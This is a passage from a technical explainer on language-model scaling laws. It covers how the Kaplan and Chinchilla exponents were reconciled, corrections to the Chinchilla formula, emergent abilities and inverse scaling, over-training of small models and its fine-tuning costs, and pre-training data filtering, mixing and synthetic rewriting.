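| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

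The output layer turns the network's last list of numbers into a probability for every vocabulary entry. Leaving it out understates the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the experiment and roughly 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, when training steps grow from very small to full size, lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model in the 2020 set-up. Some small models should have finished training by then. The batch size was also too large for the small models, which had time for only a few hundred updates. These choices distorted the results for small models and made the best size seem to grow faster than it does.

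Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the high exponent came from the learning-rate decay, which shrinks the steps towards the end of training. Matching the decay to the length of each run lowered the exponent by only about 0.03.

A power law fitted the runs in the first row of the table almost perfectly (R² = 0.999), yet the exponent was far too high. A straight line on a logarithmic graph shows only that a trend is regular within one set-up, which can be true even when the set-up is poor.

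Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. The vocabulary tables make up about half of a model when the rest of the network has 10 million parameters, but a negligible share of a large one. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to calculate the exponent for models as small as those in Kaplan's 2020 study, leaving the tables out of the parameter count, and got a value between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the tables.

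These explanations overlap, because counting the output layer adds one vocabulary-sized table back to the parameter count. But the two papers disagree on how much the counting method explains. In Porian and colleagues' runs, counting the output layer closed a little over a third of the gap, and the training settings closed the rest. Pearce and Song found that training settings mattered less than how parameters were counted. Both papers find an exponent of about 0.5, so the disagreement doesn't affect the advice on how to balance model size and data.

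### Correcting the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues published their formula with these values:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

DeepMind never released the raw results of its budget experiments, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026). *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 of the data points from a published graph by reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. DeepMind's published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind itself used.

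Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two errors. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which sounds harmless but inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because the team averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this. Early stopping also explains why they reported an implausibly narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken some 600,000 training runs to establish. The corrected formula is

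L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it gives a best ratio of around 20. It leaves out five runs that had very few tokens per parameter, where the formula does not fit well.

### Gopher and Chinchilla, predicted and measured

Hoffmann and colleagues had tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 300 billion. Putting these numbers into both formulas gives the following.

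| | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, published formula | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, published formula | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher, corrected formula | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla, corrected formula | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Under either formula, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by about 0.031 relative to Gopher's. Its extra training text lowers the predicted loss by 0.088 in the published formula and by 0.057 in the corrected one. Chinchilla therefore has the lower predicted loss under both, but the correction shrinks its advantage from 0.057 to 0.026. At the corrected figure, its typical probability for the correct token would be only 2.6% higher than Gopher's.

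The difference on benchmarks was often much larger than the small change in loss would suggest. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in 4. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. On RACE-h, a reading test for secondary schools, it scored 82.3% against 71.6%. But on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations, both scored 81.8%, and on HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues, the gap was only 1.6 points. The same change in loss therefore came with gains of between 0 and about 11 points on these benchmarks, and the formula does not predict how large the gain will be on a particular one.

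This comparison was not perfectly controlled either. Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokeniser and mix of text. By the 6ND estimate it used 17% more compute than Gopher, though Hoffmann and colleagues count the two as equal. Its training text was four times as large, and so was more likely to include some of the test material. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain such a broad lead, and it's hard to argue that Gopher's extra 210 billion parameters were a good use of compute.

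The corrected formula can also show what happens to models of other sizes with the same compute, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 960 | 2.015 |
| 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18.5 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 1.2 | 1.993 |
| 1 trillion | 96 billion | 0.1 | 2.050 |

The loss is lowest at 72 billion parameters, almost exactly Chinchilla's size, but a model with a seventh of the parameters has a loss only 0.04 higher. This is why developers who want a cheap model often train a small one on far more data per parameter than Chinchilla used. Across a hundredfold range of sizes, the loss varies by less than 0.08. Parameter count therefore predicts loss rather poorly when compute is fixed. It predicts loss well when the amount of training data is fixed or grows with model size, but in both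 cases the larger model also gets more compute.

### Fits from 2025 and 2026

The outer rows of that table are the least trustworthy, because the formula is least accurate there. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this formula, the Chinchilla form, on two large sets of runs. One, called Farseer, covers 404 combinations of 25 model sizes (100 million to 6.4 billion parameters) and 55 amounts of data (1 to 512 billion tokens). Their own set has 134 combinations. The formula was accurate in the middle of the range but off by up to several per cent where N and D were most out of balance. An error of 3% on a loss of 2 is 0.06, which is more than the difference between the first two rows of the table.

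Videau and colleagues attribute this to the plus sign between the two penalties. Adding them assumes that the benefit of more parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data. In the measurements it did depend on it, and increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. Their formula adds one exponent, k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this formula is the same as the Chinchilla formula. On the Farseer runs, letting k vary cut the average error from 1.48% to 0.47% for models larger than those in the fit, and from 1.98% to 0.88% for larger amounts of data. The benefit was less consistent for runs that had both larger models and more data than those in the fit. The error for these runs fell from 5.17% to 0.70% on Meta's own set, which had only three of them, but barely changed on Farseer's, from 2.46% to 2.31%.

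*Predictable Scale* (2025) introduced another formula with the Farseer runs, and claims that it fits and extrapolates significantly better than Chinchilla's. When Videau and colleagues refitted the formula by their own procedure on the full sets of runs, it did worse than the Chinchilla form in most comparisons. It has more adjustable constants, which may make it harder to fit. It is too early to call any one formula settled.

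The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter holds up in some tests but not in others. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper don't match the network dimensions listed beside them, with discrepancies of up to 15.2%. They refitted the law with three different counts and the ratio stayed near 20, though all three fits use the same training runs. For Pythia, an openly released family of models, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimates 60 tokens per parameter, plus or minus 38. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which better data lowered the best ratio. When Videau and colleagues extrapolated the Chinchilla formula and their own to the compute of the largest current models, the best ratios differed by a factor of 100.

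The token is also a questionable unit for measuring training data. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) describes experiments that varied how many bytes of text went into each token. The best parameter count grew in proportion to the bytes of training data, so a model needs fewer tokens per parameter when each token holds more text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the constants in nearly all its fits depended on which runs were included.

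Forecasts within a single recipe can still be accurate. The open research project Marin forecast the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin published the forecast before training the model, so it couldn't have adjusted the curve afterwards to match the result. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card of a smaller model in the series, the final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast, which took 300 times less compute than the run itself.

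### What total and active parameters buy

The scaling laws discussed so far describe dense models. A scaling law for mixture-of-experts models has to account for both the total and the active parameter count.

Early results for very large models of this kind were discouraging. In a 2022 study by Clark and colleagues, the benefit of extra experts shrank as the models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the study may have understated the benefit of extra experts because it trained all its models on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues had.

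*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of data as well as the share of experts that stay idle for each token. For a fixed training budget, pre-training loss was lowest when the model had many parameters in total but used only a small share of them for each token. As the budget grew, the best models had more parameters in total and left a larger share of them idle. Idle parameters therefore helped reduce pre-training loss, even though they add almost no computation.

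The number of active parameters seems to matter more for some tasks than one would predict from the loss. Abnar and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with the same pre-training loss. The models scored alike on most benchmarks, but the denser ones did better on reading comprehension. The researchers suggest that such tasks benefit from more computation per token, which would mean that total and active parameters contribute to performance in partly different ways. This interpretation is reasonable but rests on a few benchmarks.

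*Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, by Ludziejewski and colleagues, compares dense and mixture-of-experts models when memory limits the total parameter count. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can train on more tokens than a dense model of the same size with the same compute budget. The paper's rule of thumb is that a model with up to eight experts outperforms a compute-optimal dense model with the same total parameter count if its number of training tokens is multiplied by its number of experts. A model with four experts, for example, would need four times as much text as the dense model.

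These experiments used models of at most a few billion parameters. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives evidence that forecasting also works at a larger scale. Marin predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters, and the finished model's loss was slightly lower. But a single run can't show how much the total and active parameter counts each contributed to the result.

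It isn't obvious how to apply the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 21 tokens per total parameter, which is close to that ratio, but on about 670 per active parameter, which would suggest extreme over-training.

### From loss to task scores

Almost everyone who uses a language model cares about its performance on tasks rather than its loss. If task scores followed the loss smoothly, developers could forecast them from small experiments too, but in 2022 Wei and colleagues collected many tasks where they didn't seem to. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. As *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) summarises the pattern, models scored close to chance on tasks such as modular arithmetic and MMLU below about 10²²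 FLOP of training compute, which then meant about 10 to 13 billion parameters, and improved sharply at around 10²³ FLOP. If abilities really appear this suddenly, developers can't predict them from smaller models.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰.

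| Probability of getting each token right | Score on the ten-token answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model can improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the curves for arithmetic became smooth. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two ways of scoring, one that requires an exact match and one that credits a multiple-choice answer only if the model ranks the correct option highest. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a similarly strict score.

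I̶n a sense both sides are right.

A sum with nine of its ten digits correct is useless to a user who needs the right answer, so the jump in usefulness is real. But the reply undermines the idea that something abrupt happens inside the model at a certain size.

Later work complicates the reply but does not restore the original claim. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, models performed at chance until their pre-training loss fell below a certain level, even when smoother metrics were used. Models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss, so the threshold was a level of loss rather than a number of parameters. Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty because the result also depends on the probability the model gives each wrong option, which can rise along with the probability of the correct one.

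Marin deals with this by forecasting in two steps. It first predicts a quantity that changes smoothly, such as the probability the model gives to the correct option, then converts that into a test score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. According to the model card, scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, while the underlying probabilities improve steadily. Wei and colleagues saw scores start to rise at ten times that compute. The tests and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a threshold found with one training recipe may not hold for another.

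The second step is weaker because it requires other models that have already passed the threshold. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* proposes another method for tasks such as arithmetic, where an ordinary power law cannot reproduce the sharp turn in the scores: fitting a curve with bends directly to them. But if the small models all score at chance, their scores give little information about where the turn will come.

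### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On a few tasks, scores fell as models grew, a pattern called inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest to find examples and described eleven winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one, the model had to end a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models had memorized the saying better and were more likely to complete it in the usual way, against the instruction. Other tasks contained an easier question that distracted from the real one, or examples that were correct but misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists inverse scaling among the phenomena that test the limits of the scaling laws.

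Most of these trends didn't hold when Wei and colleagues tried the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six, they fell at first and then rose for the largest model. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had also reversed the trend on one of the tasks, in which the model judges whether a bet was sensible when the outcome happened to be bad. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, and it had also trained the model to follow instructions, so this result can't be attributed to parameter count.

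TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin and colleagues found in 2021 that larger models were generally less truthful on it, and suggested that these models had learned to imitate human errors better. Hoffmann and colleagues later measured an accuracy of 43.6% for Chinchilla and 29.5% for Gopher, without giving either model any examples. Chinchilla imitates its training text better than Gopher does, so better imitation can't be the whole problem. But Chinchilla is also the smaller model, so the result doesn't rule out that size itself did some harm.

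These cases are exceptions, and several disappeared with more compute or different training. They still show that performance on a particular task can get worse while average loss falls, and that a trend across small models can reverse.

### The limit of a fixed recipe

A scaling law isolates the effect of size only for the training recipe and data source used to fit it. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their constants depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, and so have no fundamental meaning. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their budget experiment on a second collection of web text and on computer code. Parameters and data again grew in roughly equal proportion, so this proportion carries over to other data better than the constants do.

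Changing the training recipe doesn't always help models of every size equally. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up and tuned the settings for each model, the loss fell substantially at small scales but only marginally at large ones. Adding learning-rate decay helped at large scales too. A poor recipe can therefore exaggerate the advantage of large models if it suits them better than small ones.

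The scaling laws also assume a steady supply of new text. For developers who run short of it, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes cases where compute, data or model size is the bottleneck, and extra parameters help most when it is model size.

The corrected Chinchilla formula allows a rough comparison between improving a model's training recipe and making the model larger. Suppose that better text reduced the data penalty of a model like Chinchilla by a fifth, from 0.075 to 0.060, and changed nothing else. Getting the same improvement from size alone would take about 80% more parameters, or 126 billion instead of 70 billion.

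## Experiments that improve pre-training at a fixed size

A developer who cannot add parameters can still train a model on more tokens or better ones. More tokens reduce the data penalty in the Chinchilla formula but not the size penalty. The formula can't predict the effect of better tokens, because its constants are specific to one kind of text. Researchers measure that effect by training models of the same size on the same number of tokens from different datasets and comparing the results.

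### Why developers over-train small models

The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for the compute spent on training. But a released model also takes compute whenever someone uses it, roughly 2N FLOP for each token it reads or writes. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model that reaches a given loss with the smallest total:

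total compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens processed in use

Suppose a developer expects a 13-billion-parameter model to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime, which would take 5.2 × 10²² FLOP. A 7-billion-parameter model would take only 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, and by the Chinchilla formula it can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. The extra training takes about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP, so the smaller model reduces total compute by 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17%. There is no reduction if the model is hardly used, but with 10 trillion tokens of use, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data can replace a 30-billion-parameter one and reduce total compute by 28%.

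This only works if small models keep learning at such ratios. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. The loss kept falling as the ratio increased, and average benchmark scores rose. But only the 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others stopped at 1,000 or earlier.

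The price of over-training is also fairly regular. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three collections of web text. They write M for the ratio of tokens to parameters and assume that the exponents for size and data are equal, which turns the Chinchilla formula into

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) · C^−η

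At the best ratio, the two terms in brackets are equal. At m times the best ratio, the loss above E is (m^η + m^−η)/2 times what the same compute could have achieved. The corrected Chinchilla exponents are both about 0.35, and η is half of that, so training at 32 times the best ratio raises the loss above E by about 19% at any compute budget. Gadre and colleagues used runs that took 300 times less compute to accurately predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which is 32 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. They could also predict the average error over 17 tasks, but the error on individual tasks was harder to predict.

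The best-known historical example of over-training is Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024 (Meta, 2024). Meta estimated that about 200 billion tokens would have been optimal for 8 billion parameters, but it used up to 15 trillion, or almost 1,900 per parameter. It reported that the model was still improving log-linearly, with each doubling of the data giving roughly the same gain. By the 6ND estimate, the run took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth more than Chinchilla. Over-training requires more compute from the developer but reduces the compute users need to run the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the small models do better than compute-optimal ones that take the same compute to run, although Meta also used its largest model to improve them in post-training.

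Developers have since trained small models on much more data. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) described a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 627 billion tokens as heavily over-trained, putting the optimum at 54 billion. Two years later, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) described a model of that size trained on 11 trillion tokens, and *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) one trained on 23 trillion. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* describes a 2026 model with 2.69 billion parameters, trained on 34 trillion tokens. That is about 12,600 tokens per parameter, more than 600 times the Chinchilla ratio. The total also exceeds what DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro.

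Liquid AI compared this model with Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9.7 billion parameters. The smaller model scored higher on IFBench, a test of following unusual instructions (59.2 against 56.5), but lower on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest (51.9 against 56.1). On a test of factual recall, it answered 8.1% of the questions correctly, against 21.3% for the larger model, and Liquid AI advises against using it for knowledge-heavy tasks. Liquid AI reported these figures itself, and much of the model's strength may come from its elaborate post-training.

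Developers have a further reason to over-train if they let a model try each problem several times. The compute for one answer from a 70-billion model buys ten answers from a 7-billion model. If the small model solves a problem with a probability of 10% per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add a term for the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

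L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

With a fixed budget per answer, k is inversely proportional to N, so a smaller model gets more attempts. The best model for a given training budget is then much smaller and more over-trained than the Chinchilla ratio implies. Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models on eight simple tasks, then built heavily over-trained models that performed better, as predicted. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters. The measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so it applies best where answers are easy to check, as with code that has to pass a test.

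### The loss that unlimited data would leave

The size penalty remains however much text a small model is trained on. As D grows without limit in the Chinchilla formula, the data penalty vanishes and the loss approaches a floor of E + A/N^α. At 8 billion parameters, the published constants give a floor of 1.69 + 406.4/(8 × 10⁹)^0.34, or 1.86. The table compares floors like this one with the predicted losses of the two large DeepMind models on the text they were actually trained on.

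| | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, unlimited data | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| 3 billion parameters, unlimited data | 1.93 | 2.06 |
| 8 billion parameters, unlimited data | 1.86 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Gopher, 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.99 | 2.00 |

With the published constants, an 8-billion-parameter model could eventually overtake both Gopher and Chinchilla, a 3-billion model could just about match Chinchilla, and a 1-billion model could never match either. With the corrected constants, the 8-billion model could barely overtake Gopher and never match Chinchilla, and the 3-billion model could match neither.

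The two versions disagree about the floors but hardly about the large models. Their size penalties for 8 billion parameters are almost identical, at 0.175 and 0.173, but E is 1.69 in the published formula and 1.82 in the other. The published formula also has a larger data penalty, which nearly cancels its lower E for training runs of ordinary length. Such runs determine the sum of E and the data penalty well, but not how much of that sum more data could remove, and the floor depends on that division.

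Sardana and colleagues found the same problem with their own models. They fitted the Chinchilla formula first to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter and then to larger subsets that included longer runs. The fit to the shortest runs implies a floor of roughly 1.3 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The floor rises to 1.7 and 1.8 with the intermediate subsets and 2.0 with all the data, so a formula fitted at ordinary ratios overestimates the gain from extra tokens. These floors aren't comparable with those in the table, because the text and tokens differ. None of the fits described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

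More training text can do little for a model with only 350 million parameters. According to *LFM2.5-350M*, Liquid AI extended pre-training from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens and added large-scale reinforcement learning. The MMLU-Pro score rose from 19.3 to 20.0, and the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, rose from 27.6 to 30.6, or about six questions. By the corrected formula, the extra text should lower the loss by about 0.01, compared with a size penalty of 0.51. IFBench rose much more, from 18.2 to 40.7, but the reinforcement learning is a likelier cause than the extra text.

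The floor also depends on the training text and methods, not just on size. For Llama 3 8B's 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.02, slightly worse than Gopher's. Yet Llama 3 8B scores about 66% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla. Better text may not explain the whole difference, because Llama's architecture is newer and its training text may have contained more of the test material. Still, DeepMind's constants describe its own text and methods in 2022, so a floor calculated from them is a poor guide to what an 8-billion-parameter model can do when trained on different text.

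### Over-trained models can be harder to fine-tune

A lower loss after pre-training doesn't guarantee a better finished model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pre-training, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each copy. The base model improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ordinary benchmarks. Its performance was similar to that of copies trained on half as much text. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

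Their explanation is that long training makes the parameters more fragile. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first, the base model's improvement outweighs the added damage, so the model with noise gets better too. Later, the added damage outweighs the improvement, and the loss with noise rises again. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same U-shaped curve. Smaller learning rates delay the rise in loss, but may also keep the model from learning the new task properly.

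The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence that larger models avoid it, because that model was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the effect appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes catastrophic overtraining mostly to learning-rate decay in pre-training, which lets the model settle into a region where small changes to the parameters alter its predictions a lot. Two of the models examined, SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run, with decay only at the end. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

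If that is right, a developer can keep the benefit of more tokens by fine-tuning with the smallest learning rate that works, or by lowering the learning rate less during pre-training. Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved the causal link, and most of their models have 1 to 3 billion parameters. In small controlled runs by Springer and colleagues, the learning rate fell to zero for every model, yet fragility still grew with the number of tokens. This is some evidence against the learning rate being the only cause, and the learning rate and the number of tokens probably both matter.

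Other remedies change the fine-tuning itself. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva et al., 2026) reduced the damage from over-training by moving OLMo-1B gradually, rather than abruptly, from the pre-training task to the instruction task. Mixing some pre-training text into the fine-tuning data also reduced the damage. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt et al., 2026) found that a stronger penalty on large parameters can make the pre-training loss worse but the fine-tuned model better. A developer who picks settings by pre-training loss alone may therefore pick the wrong ones.

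Over-training can also make a model a worse starting point for a larger one. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports that heavily trained models gain less from a second stage of pre-training, including when developers first double their size. Developers still over-train models despite these drawbacks. Roberts and colleagues found that over-trained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning, even though they were harder to fine-tune.

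### Filtering and deduplication

Most pre-training text comes from the web, and a raw crawl contains navigation menus, advertisements, spam and machine-generated filler. Developers use simple rules to remove pages that are in the wrong language, have too few words or consist mostly of symbols. They then often use a classifier, a small model that scores each page for quality, and keep only the best-scoring pages.

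Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up *DataComp-LM* to compare such methods fairly. Participants start from the same 240 trillion tokens of web text and use the same training code at a given model size, so only the selection of text differs. The best filter was a simple classifier trained to distinguish random web pages from instructions with good answers and popular explanations on Reddit. The team kept the top-scoring tenth of the text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, most of them from this selection, reached 64% on MMLU. That was 6.6 points more than MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with open data, with 40% less compute. Averaged over 53 tasks, it was about level with Llama 3 8B, which had used 6.6 times as much compute. The comparison with Llama isn't controlled, unlike the rankings of datasets within *DataComp-LM*.

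In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) filtered web pages by educational value. They had Llama 3 70B grade about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for usefulness in teaching, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades. Keeping only pages with a grade of at least 3 reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, and they called the result FineWeb-Edu. They then trained models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered text. The filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Training on FineWeb-Edu took about a tenth as many tokens as training on some older datasets to reach the same MMLU score.

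This gain depends partly on what the tests cover. Pages that resemble textbooks help with exam questions, but a stricter threshold made the models worse on the everyday situations in HellaSwag and PIQA. A filter shifts the model's limited training towards some subjects and away from others, rather than improving text in general. If the benchmarks cover the favoured subjects, they overstate the benefit.

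Deduplication removes repeated text from training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, they report that 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on deduplicated data repeated memorized text about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

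But more deduplication isn't always better. The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all its snapshots of the web, and to its surprise this barely improved the models. Removing them separately within each snapshot worked better. In one of the oldest snapshots, the global method had removed about 90% of the text, and the text it kept was worse than the text it removed. Good pages tend to reappear from one crawl to the next, while some junk appears only once.

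### Mixing

After cleaning the text, the developer has to decide how much of it should be web pages, code, mathematics, books and other languages. Testing mixtures on a full-sized model is too expensive, so researchers use small models to look for a good mixture. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues trained a 280-million-parameter model, giving more weight to the sources on which it lagged furthest behind a reference model. They then used the resulting proportions to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model scored 6.5 points higher on average than one trained on the same collection with the original proportions, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

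Many developers now also change the data mixture during training. The recipe for Nanbeige4-3B shifts in stages to more strictly selected text, so that the model trains on the best text while the learning rate is falling.

*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, 2026) describes a 950-million-parameter model that matches or beats Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens, 11.7% of the 36 trillion used for Qwen3-0.6B. The paper attributes much of the model's performance to careful data selection. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the model has about 50% more parameters than Qwen3-0.6B and its post-training also differs.

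A different kind of experiment measures what text about a particular skill contributes. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on complete games but ignored 90% of the predictions at positions where a player is in check. The models still learned to get out of check, but later. When the ignored predictions were restored, models that had trained without any of them learned the skill with less than 1% of the tokens needed from scratch, or 3 to 7.5% counting the steps needed to restart training. Much of the skill had come from the rest of the games. Text on a subject evidently teaches that subject and also lets a model learn related subjects with less training. This may be why a training mixture with plenty of code can help with tasks other than programming.

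### Rewriting and synthetic text

Strict filters discard about nine tenths of the web, which is a problem for developers who want to train on 15 trillion tokens or more. These developers can have a language model rewrite poor pages. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrase pages from C4, for example as encyclopaedia entries or as questions and answers. Models trained on a mixture of original and rewritten text reached the same quality about three times faster than models trained on the originals alone.

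Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia combined this method with milder filtering in *Nemotron-CC* (2024). They used several classifiers, and a page had to pass only one of them. They also added 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text to 4.4 trillion original ones, rewriting poor pages more cleanly and also turning good pages into question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts. In tests of 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens each, the best part of the new collection gave a score 5.6 points higher on MMLU than the *DataComp-LM* selection. The full collection only matched that selection, but it has four times as many distinct original tokens, so a model can train on it for longer before the text repeats. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half from this collection, beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU but by only 0.5 points on average over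 ten tasks.

Among the experiments of 2025, *BeyondWeb* has some of the largest reported gains. Maini, Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that sells this kind of data work, rewrote web text in many styles and trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on it. At 8 billion parameters, training on the rewritten text reached the same accuracy up to 7.7 times faster than training on ordinary web text, and 2.7 times faster than training on Nvidia's synthetic text. A 3-billion model trained on 180 billion tokens of the rewritten text did better than an 8-billion model trained on the same number of tokens from Cosmopedia, an earlier collection of synthetic textbooks. Better text therefore made up for having less than half the parameters, though the comparison was with a fairly weak dataset and used 14 benchmarks that the company chose.

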